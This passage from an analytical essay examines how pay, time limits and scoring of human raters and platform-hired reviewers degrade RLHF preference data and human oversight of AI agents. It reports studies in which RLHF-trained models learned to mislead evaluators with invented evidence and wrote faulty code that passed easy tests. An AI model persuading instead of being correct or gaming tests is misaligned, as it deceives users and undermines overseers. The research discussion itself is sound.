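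Liu and colleagues, who proposed repeating comparisons to test raters, model a careless rater as someone who sometimes chooses at random. Choosing at random on 30% of comparisons has the same effect as flipping 15% of choices. Random choices can weaken a majority but never reverse it, whereas a shared habit reverses this majority once about 29% of raters have it.

The habit also affects how the reward model scores other answers. Suppose the correct answer is the longer one in half of all comparisons. When it is longer, support for it rises to 0.60 × 0.70 + 0.40 = 82%, a score difference of 1.52. A reward model that adds points for correctness and for length would fit both kinds of comparison by giving 0.60 points for being correct and 0.92 for being longer. It would then score a long wrong answer above a short correct one on questions that no rater had seen.

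Liu and colleagues cite research that found noise above 20% in many preference datasets. That figure alone doesn't show how much harm the noise does, because it doesn't separate random mistakes from shared ones, and some of the apparent noise may be legitimate disagreement.

### What raters miss

There is strong evidence that raters make mistakes, but it doesn't establish that their working conditions cause some of those mistakes, or that the mistakes affect the models people use.

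In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. Crowd workers on Prolific marked errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowd workers missed factual errors, and missed more of them in assertive texts.

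Other workers rated the quality of the same texts, and more assertive texts tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 is perfect). Better answers may also sound more confident, so the correlation doesn't prove that tone raised the scores. The comparison of errors is stronger evidence, although the researchers acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased.

Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. In a companion experiment, the researchers admitted only people with a 100% approval rate on earlier tasks, and included answers to the wrong question as an attention check. Raters scored these mismatched answers lower more than 97% of the time. Yet in their overall scores, they gave factual errors much less weight than refusals to answer a reasonable request. Factual errors, such as a wrong date, are harder to notice than refusals.

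For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired 35 evaluators through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages. For each question, the evaluator saw the passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct.

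The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, which would take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Evaluators earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one, so they had a good reason to be accurate. Even so, before the model had any human feedback training, they accepted 41% of the wrong answers in one version of the test and 47% in the other. The time limit probably caused some of these mistakes, but the study had no comparison group without one.

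### Whether working conditions cause the mistakes

To find out whether working conditions cause mistakes, researchers have to change the conditions while keeping the work the same. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 people on Prolific. Each participant checked ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures and planted errors among them, but told participants on screen that they came from an AI system. A randomly chosen group only had to mark wrong figures as incorrect, while the others also had to type in the right ones.

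People who had to supply the correction marked fewer figures as wrong. They let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was 68%, close to the others' 66%. The difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. A company that tracked only accuracy would have missed the change in behaviour. The two groups' accuracy was similar partly because the scored figures were a fairly even mix, four wrong and three right. If nearly all had been wrong, the same reluctance to correct would have lowered accuracy.

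This is good evidence that people give an answer less often when it takes more work. Something similar could happen if a rating project required a written justification for "much better" but not for "slightly better". Raters might then report weaker preferences than they have, and the reward model would learn smaller differences.

Beck and colleagues also offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was too small or seemed out of reach, or because people were already doing their best. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, but only 31% of errors that they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot. A bonus can't give people that understanding in the middle of a task. Scoring people and paying them for the result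 therefore doesn't always change what they do, which counts against the simplest version of the third premise.

The evidence on fatigue is weaker. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language. Over seven batches, the students' agreement fell from 0.92 to 0.60, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Two of them also began giving the same label to more tweets in a row, as people might if they had stopped thinking about each one.

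The students became faster too, but speed doesn't seem to explain the fall in agreement. Agreement held steady while their speed increased most, and dropped most sharply after their pace had levelled off. The best predictor was how close together in time the students labelled the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. The students spread the later batches over more days, partly during a period of tests and deadlines.

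Fatigue could produce this pattern, but so could a gradual change in what each student counted as negative. Students who label the same tweet within a minute may also be sitting together and talking, which would raise their agreement without making them more accurate. With three people and no random assignment, the study can't separate these explanations. Agreement for the whole project was still a respectable 0.76, which shows that an average can hide a decline.

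*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement, cites research in which strict viewing limits reduced performance and long sessions without breaks made people's answers more variable. It recommends hourly rates that reflect how long the work really takes, with more pay for harder items. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) studies side-by-side preference ratings. It reports that quality fell by 0.08 per hour among people who simply picked a winner, and by 0.03 among those who used the paper's own method. These figures are weak evidence because each group had five people and the paper doesn't explain the units.

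Pay per task also gives workers a reason to hand the work to a chatbot. In June 2023, for *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 per summary of a medical abstract and warned that they would check some summaries by hand. They then trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from ones that people had written for an earlier study. The classifier flagged 33% to 46% of the workers' 46 summaries as written with a language model, depending on the confidence threshold.

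Keystroke records gave the estimate some support. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human. But the sample was only 46 summaries, and the estimates range from 20% to 61% once the statistical margin is included. The researchers also had no comparison group paid by the hour, so they could not show that pay per task caused the behaviour.

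Writing summaries is closer to writing rubrics and ideal answers than to choosing between two responses, but a rater could still paste both responses into a chatbot and ask which is better. The developer would then be paying for human judgement but getting a model's, and raters who used the same chatbot would share its biases. Catching this is a better reason to monitor raters' screens than checking whether they look busy.

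### Whether the mistakes reach models that people use

Wen and colleagues also found that evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the models were trained on human feedback. The share they accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the reading test and from 47% to 70% in the other, while the models' accuracy hardly improved. In a programming test, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, and the share of faulty programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%.

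After training, the models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the simple tests the students wrote. When the researchers instead rewarded models for being correct, the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, not the training method, caused most of the problem.

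None of this shows that the Upwork evaluators' time limit damaged a model. The limit was three minutes both before and after training, and the evaluators' judgements were never used in the reward. One of the two reward models for the reading test was trained on judgements from people who had no time limit, and the other on judgements from users of Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots. The programming reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests.

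Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious problem in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the experiment's code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that about 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, so the model being trained usually couldn't have found the correct answer. The reward model saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. It could reward an argument for sounding good but couldn't check it against the passage.

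Chandna and colleagues then repeated one version of the reading test with the full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they saw no sign of the model gaining reward while becoming less accurate. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. Missing information therefore explains much of why the original models failed to improve, but not every difference between the two experiments.

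Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, the second reading test or the programming test. Wen and colleagues told them that the design deliberately limited information because human judges often have little information too. That is a reasonable defence of the reward model's limits, but a weaker defence of training a model on questions it can't answer. The original experiment still shows that a model can learn to persuade when only persuasion is rewarded. It is poor evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training, although Chandna and colleagues consider the general risk plausible.

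Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, a publicly released model trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality scores. Human feedback may be the reason, but the models also differed in size, training data and much else.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* sets out how researchers might trace the effect of one working condition, psychological strain, on a model. It hypothesizes that raters who spend long periods with distressing material might begin to prefer answers that comfort the user first and leave practical advice for later. The paper offers no direct evidence that strain changed raters' state while they compared answers, or that such a change affected any particular model. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling.

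Even a small effect could matter, according to the paper's arithmetic. If a fraction *f* of ratings comes from people under strain, and strain changes their chance of choosing the comforting answer by *δ*, the average preference changes by *f* × *δ*. If *f* is 20% and *δ* is 15 percentage points, the average shifts by three points. If raters would otherwise split evenly between two answers, this shift creates a score difference of ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12.

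The chatbot's training can then enlarge the shift. In the idealised case, the odds of producing the comforting answer instead of the other one are multiplied by

e^(0.12 / *λ*)

where *λ* is the strength of the penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its earlier behaviour. If *λ* is 1, the odds rise by about 13%. If it is 0.1, they more than triple. Hiring more raters wouldn't remove the shift if the new ones worked under the same conditions.

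The paper proposes an audit in which chatbots answer 200 prompts about grief and abuse, loneliness, neutral matters, and situations where it's unclear whether a chatbot should refuse. If models became more comforting only when users were distressed, that would fit the hypothesis but wouldn't prove it, because a company might have chosen that style deliberately. Researchers would need companies' private records to test whether raters' preferences change as they see more distressing material.

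### What might remove the mistakes

Companies have several ways to prevent mistakes or remove them from the data, so bad working conditions could harm raters but have little effect on a model.

Screening can find some careless raters. In an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, Liu and colleagues found that those who answered every hidden test item correctly were also more accurate on the other comparisons. But the crowd workers who missed errors in assertive texts also had excellent records, and dropping raters with low agreement rates did not improve OpenAI's early reward model for summaries.

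A pass mark can limit effort as well. In Liu and colleagues' mathematical model, a rater who expects many test items can predict fairly well whether she will pass, so she has a reason to do just enough to pass. The company can respond by raising the pass mark, but it then fails a larger number of careful raters because of bad luck or errors in the answer key.

Aggregating ratings works well against random mistakes but badly against shared ones. In the comparison where random flips reduced support for the correct answer to 64%, a majority vote of five such raters would choose the correct answer about 75% of the time. In the comparison where 40% of raters always chose the longer answer, support was 42%, and a majority vote of five would be right only about 35% of the time. A company would do better to check for this habit directly, for example by including test items whose correct answer is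 the shorter one.

Expert raters should help most when mistakes come from a lack of knowledge. An accountant, with or without a bonus, would probably have caught many of the emissions errors that Beck and colleagues' participants missed. But expertise doesn't make up for every time limit. The students in Wen and colleagues' programming test knew Python and could run the code, yet they accepted 30% of the faulty programs before the model was trained on a reward.

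Automated grading can avoid human mistakes altogether if a computer can check the whole answer, as with a calculation that has one correct result. A partial check may create new problems. Wen and colleagues fully automated their programming reward, and the model learned to write programs that passed easy tests and failed harder ones.

Using a language model as the judge also removes the tired or hurried rater, but the judge may have learned from such raters' choices. Part of the training of Tulu 3, an open model, used GPT-4o to choose between answers. If GPT-4o had picked up a bias from earlier human feedback, it could pass that bias on to Tulu 3, even though those raters never worked on Tulu 3. A later stage of training rewarded answers that a computer could check, so it needed no new preference ratings. As more training moves to such tasks, raters' working conditions should matter less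 for mathematics and programming than for advice, style and emotional support.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could randomly assign raters to different working conditions and then train models on what each group produced. Varying three conditions at once would make eight groups. Half of the raters would earn an hourly wage, and the other half would be paid per comparison, at a rate that gave a typical rater the same hourly pay. Half would have plenty of time, and the other half would have a time limit that many found too short. All raters would receive a quality score, but only half would lose access to the project if their score fell below a pass mark.

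All the raters would judge the same comparisons. For some comparisons, experts with no time limit would decide in advance which answer is right, including cases where the wrong answer is longer or more confident. Others would be matters of taste, to test whether a pass mark makes raters hide minority opinions.

The researchers should recruit raters before assigning them to groups, because careful raters might avoid a job that pays per task. They should also record who quits. If slow, careful raters left the group with the tight time limit, its data would get worse even if the remaining raters worked just as they had before. A company would care both about losing careful raters and about raters becoming less careful, but the two problems call for different remedies.

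Suppose the researchers want to detect a fall in accuracy from 70% to 67%. By the usual statistical standards, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real effect, they would need about 3,800 independent ratings under each condition. One person's ratings tend to resemble each other, however. If each rater judges 50 comparisons and the correlation between her ratings is 0.05, the required number grows by a factor of

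1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.45

That makes about 13,000 ratings, or 260 raters, per condition. Each rater counts in all three tests (pay, time and scoring), so 520 people would be enough. At ten minutes a comparison and $20 an hour, wages would come to about $87,000. Testing whether the conditions make each other worse, such as a tight time limit combined with a pass mark, would take more people.

The researchers would then train several reward models on each group's ratings, since training results vary by chance, and use them to train chatbots. Experts would check each chatbot's answers without knowing which group's ratings were used to train it. The researchers should also repeat the training after cleaning the data with ordinary screening and aggregation, to see whether these methods remove any harm.

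The first comparison should use the same number of ratings from each group, to isolate the quality of the ratings. A second should give each group the same budget. If a tight time limit halves the time per rating, the company can buy twice as many ratings at the same hourly wage, and the extra data might make up for some of the mistakes.

If the groups' ratings didn't differ, the third premise would fail for these forms of pay, time limit and scoring. If the ratings differed but the chatbots were equally good, working conditions would affect raters' judgements without doing much harm to users. A university could run this experiment on an open model, but only a developer could trace the ratings' effect on a commercial product, where later rounds of training might weaken or hide it.

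## Reviewers hired through platforms as human oversight

Even a model trained on perfect preference data would sometimes make mistakes, because no set of comparisons covers every case. Somebody has to catch those mistakes while the system is in use. The fourth premise is that reviewers would catch fewer mistakes if companies hired and managed them like raters.

### Why rating is weaker than reviewing

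Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers, and a $40,000 invoice arrives with new bank details, a common sign of fraud. Months earlier, a rater may have preferred answers in which the model checked changed bank details before paying. Her choice would have made such checks slightly more likely on every invoice, but she can't stop this payment. A reviewer sees the invoice before the money is sent and can hold the payment.

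A rater usually can't stop a release. If she notices something dangerous, she can pick the other answer, leave a comment if the form allows one, or skip the task. The developer decides how much her choice counts, and she seldom learns how the finished model behaves. A developer can therefore truthfully say that thousands of people judged its model before release, even if none of them had the power to delay it.

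Some jobs combine reviewing and rating. If a reviewer holds payment on the invoice and the developer uses her decision as training data, she has also rated the agent. A tester whose failing grade blocks a launch is closer to a reviewer than to a rater, although she works before release.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. It argues that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions.

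| Condition | What it requires | Typical rater | Reviewer hired through a platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | Slight influence on a later model, no power to stop it | Real if the client acts on her rejections |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | Sees the answers, but seldom who will use them or what followed | Depends on how much of the agent's record and the client's business she can see |
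| Self-control | She can choose any available course of action and carry it out | Fatigue can weaken it | Fatigue can weaken it, as can boredom when nearly everything is correct |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | May conflict with wanting to match an answer key | May conflict with wanting to keep a client |

How much of each she needs depends on the system. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone checking an admissions tool may only need to be able to disregard its recommendations.

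Sterz and colleagues distinguish real options from "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. A real option can still be unattractive. If a reviewer can hold the $40,000 payment but expects to lose work for doing so, she has causal power, but the platform's scoring affects her intentions. If the client's staff routinely release whatever she holds, her option to hold payments is a pseudo-option, and no change to her pay would make her oversight effective.

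Platforms can easily weaken a reviewer's epistemic access. Many raters don't know who the client is, and a reviewer without that information can't tell whether a foreign supplier is normal for the business. Under time pressure, she may also have to decide before she has read what the agent did.

Self-control includes the ability to stay attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. They also describe "learned carelessness", in which people stop checking a system after relying on it for a long time without bad consequences. Lack of sleep makes it even harder for freelancers who work at night for clients abroad to stay attentive. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops about the design of oversight jobs, recommends stimulating tasks and autonomy,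 which are hard to provide when the work is a queue of near-identical approvals.

Conflicting roles can undermine even an honest reviewer's intention to oversee well. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who has to prevent unfair hiring but also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict when the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper. A freelancer faces a similar conflict if she has to stop bad payments and also please the client who rates her.

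Sterz and colleagues hold that a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens. On this view, a company that blames a reviewer for a mistake she had no time to notice is blaming someone who was not fully responsible for it. In an experiment about a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. The experiment measured how people felt, which may differ from how much they knew or could have done.

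### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU will soon require human oversight of some AI systems, but it won't require the overseers to be employees. Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems during the period in which they are in use, so collecting ratings before release doesn't satisfy it. The provider, meaning the company that supplies the system, has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text, those people must be able to:

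- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor how it is working;
- stay aware that they may rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override what it produces;
- interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar.

Each item applies only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Sterz and colleagues link the last two items mainly to causal power, and they link understanding and interpretation to epistemic access. They find little in the law that corresponds to fitting intentions, although the threat of fines gives companies a reason to take oversight seriously.

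The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", but leaves it free to organise its own resources. So a retailer that uses software to screen job applications could probably hire a freelancer to check the rejections. The retailer would still have to suspend the software if it had reason to think that using it as instructed posed a serious risk. A freelancer who spots such a risk therefore needs a way to tell someone at the retailer who can suspend the software.

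Neither article protects a reviewer who objects. The Platform Work Directive bars platforms from punishing people who override automated decisions about platform workers, but this doesn't cover a freelancer who checks job applications for a retailer. She could argue that she lacks "authority" or "support" if she loses work for objecting, though that reading is untested.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives companies more time to prepare. It postponed these rules to December 2, 2027 for a group of high-risk systems that includes software used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the rules apply from August 2, 2028. A system already in use on the relevant date is covered only if its design later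 changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which providers and public authorities must bring into compliance by August 2, 2030. A screening tool that a retailer begins using in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 14 unless its design changes significantly.

The same regulation requires companies to support the AI literacy of their staff and of others who operate AI systems on their behalf, which appears to include freelance reviewers. But much of the work clients buy on marketplaces, such as logos, marketing copy and bookkeeping, normally falls outside the high-risk categories. The contract mostly determines the standard of review for an agent that pays invoices.

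### Services that sell human checking

Upwork has begun to promote people as partners for AI agents. In November 2025 it published a study of more than 300 real client projects, according to VentureBeat. Upwork reported that completion rates were up to 70% higher when agents worked with human experts than when they worked alone. If this is a relative increase, an agent that finished 40 out of 100 projects alone would have finished at most 68 with an expert's help. The projects were simple, of a kind that makes up less than 6% of the value of work on the marketplace, and agents have improved since.

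*What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You*, an article in People Managing People, reports that agents in Upwork's benchmark completed between 4% and 68% of the simplest tasks. Feedback from experts raised completion rates but took much more time, and it never produced reliable results across all jobs. The article adds that Upwork now sells finished work that people and AI systems produce together.

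These are measures of productivity. An expert who tells an agent that a logo has the wrong colours helps it finish, and a client may be willing to pay for that. To assess her as a reviewer, Upwork would have to record how often she stopped work that should not have gone ahead and how often she stopped work that was fine.

On other services, the AI agent looks for the person. Humwork connects a stuck AI agent to an engineer, lawyer, marketer or designer in under 30 seconds, according to *Humwork*, a profile by its investor, Y Combinator. Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, said that clients' agents had been posting jobs on the marketplace, so far without much success (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026, *Upwork’s CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*).

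RentAHuman, which launched in February 2026, goes furthest by letting AI agents hire people for errands and other tasks software can't do. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) mentions dog-walking, deliveries and in-person verification. In Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, one of the founders describes the idea as turning people into endpoints that software can call. He or she also says the platform reached 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks, which works out to four cents a month per user. A reporter who looked for work there for two days earned nothing, according to the headline of Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

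Few of these errands involve checking an AI system's work, but the way they are paid for matters for oversight. According to HRD's *AI’s latest side hustle*, the agent can set the requirements and check that the person has met them before it releases the money. If a service sold review on those terms, a reviewer who rejected an agent's work would depend on that same agent for her pay. She might also struggle to find anyone to complain to, since JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person.

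For a reviewer, how the service pays her, how it scores her, and whether anyone has to act on her rejection matter more than how fast it can find her. On an ordinary Upwork contract, she is paid and scored like any other freelancer, and the client decides how much power she has to reject work. It is unclear whether the same terms apply when Upwork itself sells the finished work, or how Humwork pays and scores its experts. An expert can advise an agent to stop, but her advice is binding only if the agent's operator has set up the software to obey it.

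### How well people catch a system's mistakes

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews earlier research and describes two kinds of mistake that people make when they work with automated systems. They follow wrong advice, or they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. A reviewer makes the first mistake if she approves the $40,000 payment because the agent recommends it, and the second if she checks only the invoices the agent marked as suspicious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that this tendency, called automation bias, persists with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. Its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

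The greenhouse gas experiment by Beck and colleagues, in which people flagged fewer errors when they had to supply corrections, came close to testing reviewers. Just under half of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation a week before the task. Among them, sceptics were more accurate than enthusiasts, rejecting more correct figures but accepting fewer wrong ones.

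The study did not assign these attitudes at random, so sceptics may have been more careful for other reasons, although the difference remained after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Participants who had not taken the survey performed like the enthusiasts. A company that hires from such a platform without asking about attitudes may therefore get rather trusting reviewers.

Early experience with the system made no clear difference. Half of the participants saw three wrong suggestions at the start and half saw three correct ones, and the two groups then did about equally well on the remaining seven. A company shouldn't count on a few early failures to make its reviewers vigilant. The experiment probably understates the problem of boredom, because errors were common and the task had only ten items. Participants also didn't risk losing future work if they rejected too many suggestions.

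Salaried officials with real authority have also overseen algorithms poorly. Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Green concluded that most evidence shows people can't reliably do what these policies expect.

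Police in London, for example, judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode recommendations based on a risk score, but frequently to jail defendants recommended for release. Green also cites a more encouraging case, in which staff screening child neglect reports in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

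Green argues that weak oversight can be worse than none, because it makes a faulty system look safe and shifts the blame for its mistakes to junior staff. He proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review. He wrote about governments, but a company that advertises "human-checked" AI could give customers the same kind of evidence.

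These findings make the fourth premise harder to establish. If trained police officers and judges oversee algorithms poorly, poor oversight by platform reviewers wouldn't show that scores and removal rules were the cause. None of these studies compares equally skilled reviewers with and without such rules. The case for the premise rests mainly on the incentives the rules create.

### What an objection costs the reviewer

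The following figures are invented. Suppose a platform pays a reviewer a $2 bonus when the client confirms her objection. When the client overrules her, her score falls and she loses $10 in future work. Approving an item earns no bonus and carries no penalty. If she thinks an objection has probability *p* of being confirmed, objecting pays on average when

2*p* − 10(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 10/12 ≈ 83%

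If the reviewer is 70% sure the $40,000 invoice is fraudulent, and expects the client to find out whether it is, objecting would cost her $1.60 on average. She is therefore better off financially if she approves a payment she believes is probably fraudulent.

The client would want her to object at a much lower probability of fraud. If holding a legitimate payment costs the client $100 and paying a fraudulent one costs $40,000, the client benefits from a hold whenever the chance of fraud is above 100/40,100, or about 0.25%. The reviewer can see the same invoice, understand it perfectly and have a working button to hold the payment, yet still use a threshold more than 300 times too high.

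An overruled objection may still be correct. Suppose the client's staff confirm only 80% of correct objections, because the rest are hard to explain or come at a busy time. Even when the reviewer is certain she is right, she expects to lose 40 cents by objecting (0.8 × $2 − 0.2 × $10 = −$0.40), so she would never object if money were all that mattered to her.

Penalties for missed errors would make her more willing to object. If a missed fraud cost her $50 in future work, and the platform traced one in five back to her, each fraudulent invoice she approved would cost her $10 on average. She would then object whenever she was more than 45% sure (10/22) that an invoice was fraudulent. But platforms learn about overruled objections almost at once, whereas a missed fraud may surface months after her contract has ended. A score based on the earliest information will therefore tend to penalize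 objecting more than approving.

Many people would stop a fraud even if it cost them money. In the version without penalties for missed errors, a reviewer who values stopping a fraud at $20 would object once she put the chance of fraud at about 31%. Her fitting intentions lead her to object, and a platform that charges her for objecting relies on those intentions while weakening them.

### Objections to the fourth premise

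Companies can avoid relying on a single freelancer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three roles for people: approving each decision, monitoring and stepping in on exceptions, or setting goals and reviewing overall results. It recommends combining them according to the stakes. In the invoice example, software could pay bills under $500, a freelancer could watch for unusual ones, and the finance director could sign anything above $10,000. The $40,000 invoice would then need the director's signature even if the freelancer said nothing about it.

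Adding reviewers helps most when they have different reasons to stay silent. If each reviewer misses 40% of errors, two who judge independently will both miss only 16%. But if two reviewers face the same 83% threshold and each is 70% sure an item is wrong, both will approve it. The AI Act requires at least two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, with possible exceptions for police and border control. A company copying this rule could pair a freelancer with an employee whose pay doesn't depend on how many items get through.

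AI assistance has a similar limit. A second model can read every step of an agent's record without tiring and flag the few that a person should check. But a reviewer who comes to trust that selection will miss whatever the second model misses, so someone still has to check a random sample of the rest.

Employees also face pressure to approve. An accountant who holds up a payment that her manager wants made on Friday may put a promotion at risk, and she could lose far more than a freelancer does on a platform. A freelancer with ten clients may find it easier to annoy one of them. The threshold formula applies to anyone who stands to lose something by objecting, whatever their contract says. The fourth premise is therefore easier to defend if it covers reviewers who stand to lose a lot by objecting, rather than everyone who finds work through a platform.

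The best argument for hiring reviewers through platforms is that they may know more than a firm's own staff. A small firm can't employ a tax lawyer, a cardiologist and a native speaker of Estonian, but it may be able to hire each for an hour. Suppose an in-house generalist recognises half of an agent's errors and reports all of them, while a specialist on a platform recognises 90% but is only sure enough to risk objecting to 60% of those. The specialist stops 54% of the errors, slightly more than the generalist's 50%. If objecting carried no risk for her, she would stop 90%. The firm is right to hire her, but it loses much of the benefit if the platform makes her afraid to object.

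### Designing the reviewer's job

A platform should not lower a reviewer's score or reduce her access to work because an objection she made in good faith was overruled. It should also drop the $2 bonus for confirmed objections, because a reviewer who loses nothing when she is overruled would then have a reason to object to everything. It could pay her for her time instead, and look into her work if she objects far more or less often than others who see similar cases.

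Objecting should take no more effort than approving. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who have to file a report whenever they override a system may let its mistakes pass. A reviewer could instead hold the payment with one click, and the client's staff could ask questions afterwards. If she runs out of time, the payment should stay on hold rather than go through automatically, because she hasn't approved it.

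Companies also need to test whether the review works. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development and clinical trials, treats human review as a control that needs its own testing, since heavy workloads, missing information and badly placed approval steps can weaken it. Auditors could randomly sample cases that a reviewer approved or objected to and have an independent expert judge them without seeing her decisions.

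An audit needs a large sample to find rare errors. If 1% of approved payments are wrong, an audit of 100 has a 37% chance of finding none. With 300, the chance falls to about 5%. A company can learn more quickly by adding invoices with known faults to the queue, as intermediaries do with test items. It should include faults that take some knowledge to spot, since a reviewer who catches every misspelt name may still miss a breach of the tax rules.

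Audits don't settle disputed cases, so reviewers need a way to appeal. Appeals should go to a person who understands the subject and gains nothing from an approval, and large or irreversible actions should stay on hold until that person decides. Appeals matter even where the platform keeps its penalties. In the invented example, if the client confirms 95% of correct objections instead of 80%, a reviewer who is certain an objection is correct goes from an expected loss of 40 cents to an expected gain of $1.40.

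Reviewers also need enough paid time to judge. An agent's record might have 90 steps, and at 20 seconds a step it takes half an hour to read. If the fee assumes ten minutes, a reviewer who reads everything earns a third of the advertised hourly rate. She will also judge more independently if she records her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, which *Trusting the Tool*, a review of research, lists among the methods that reduce over-reliance. It also found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is much easier than doing the task alone. For the suspicious invoice, the agent should show the supplier's old and new bank details side by side instead of a paragraph on why the payment is safe.

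Finally, reviewers should learn the outcomes of their decisions. The client can send these without revealing its name, even after the contract has ended. A reviewer who holds a payment soon learns from a phone call to the supplier whether she was right, but she hears about a payment she approved only if somebody later discovers fraud. She will therefore see more of her false alarms than of her misses, and may gradually become too lenient. The client can correct this by also sending her the results of audits of payments she approved.
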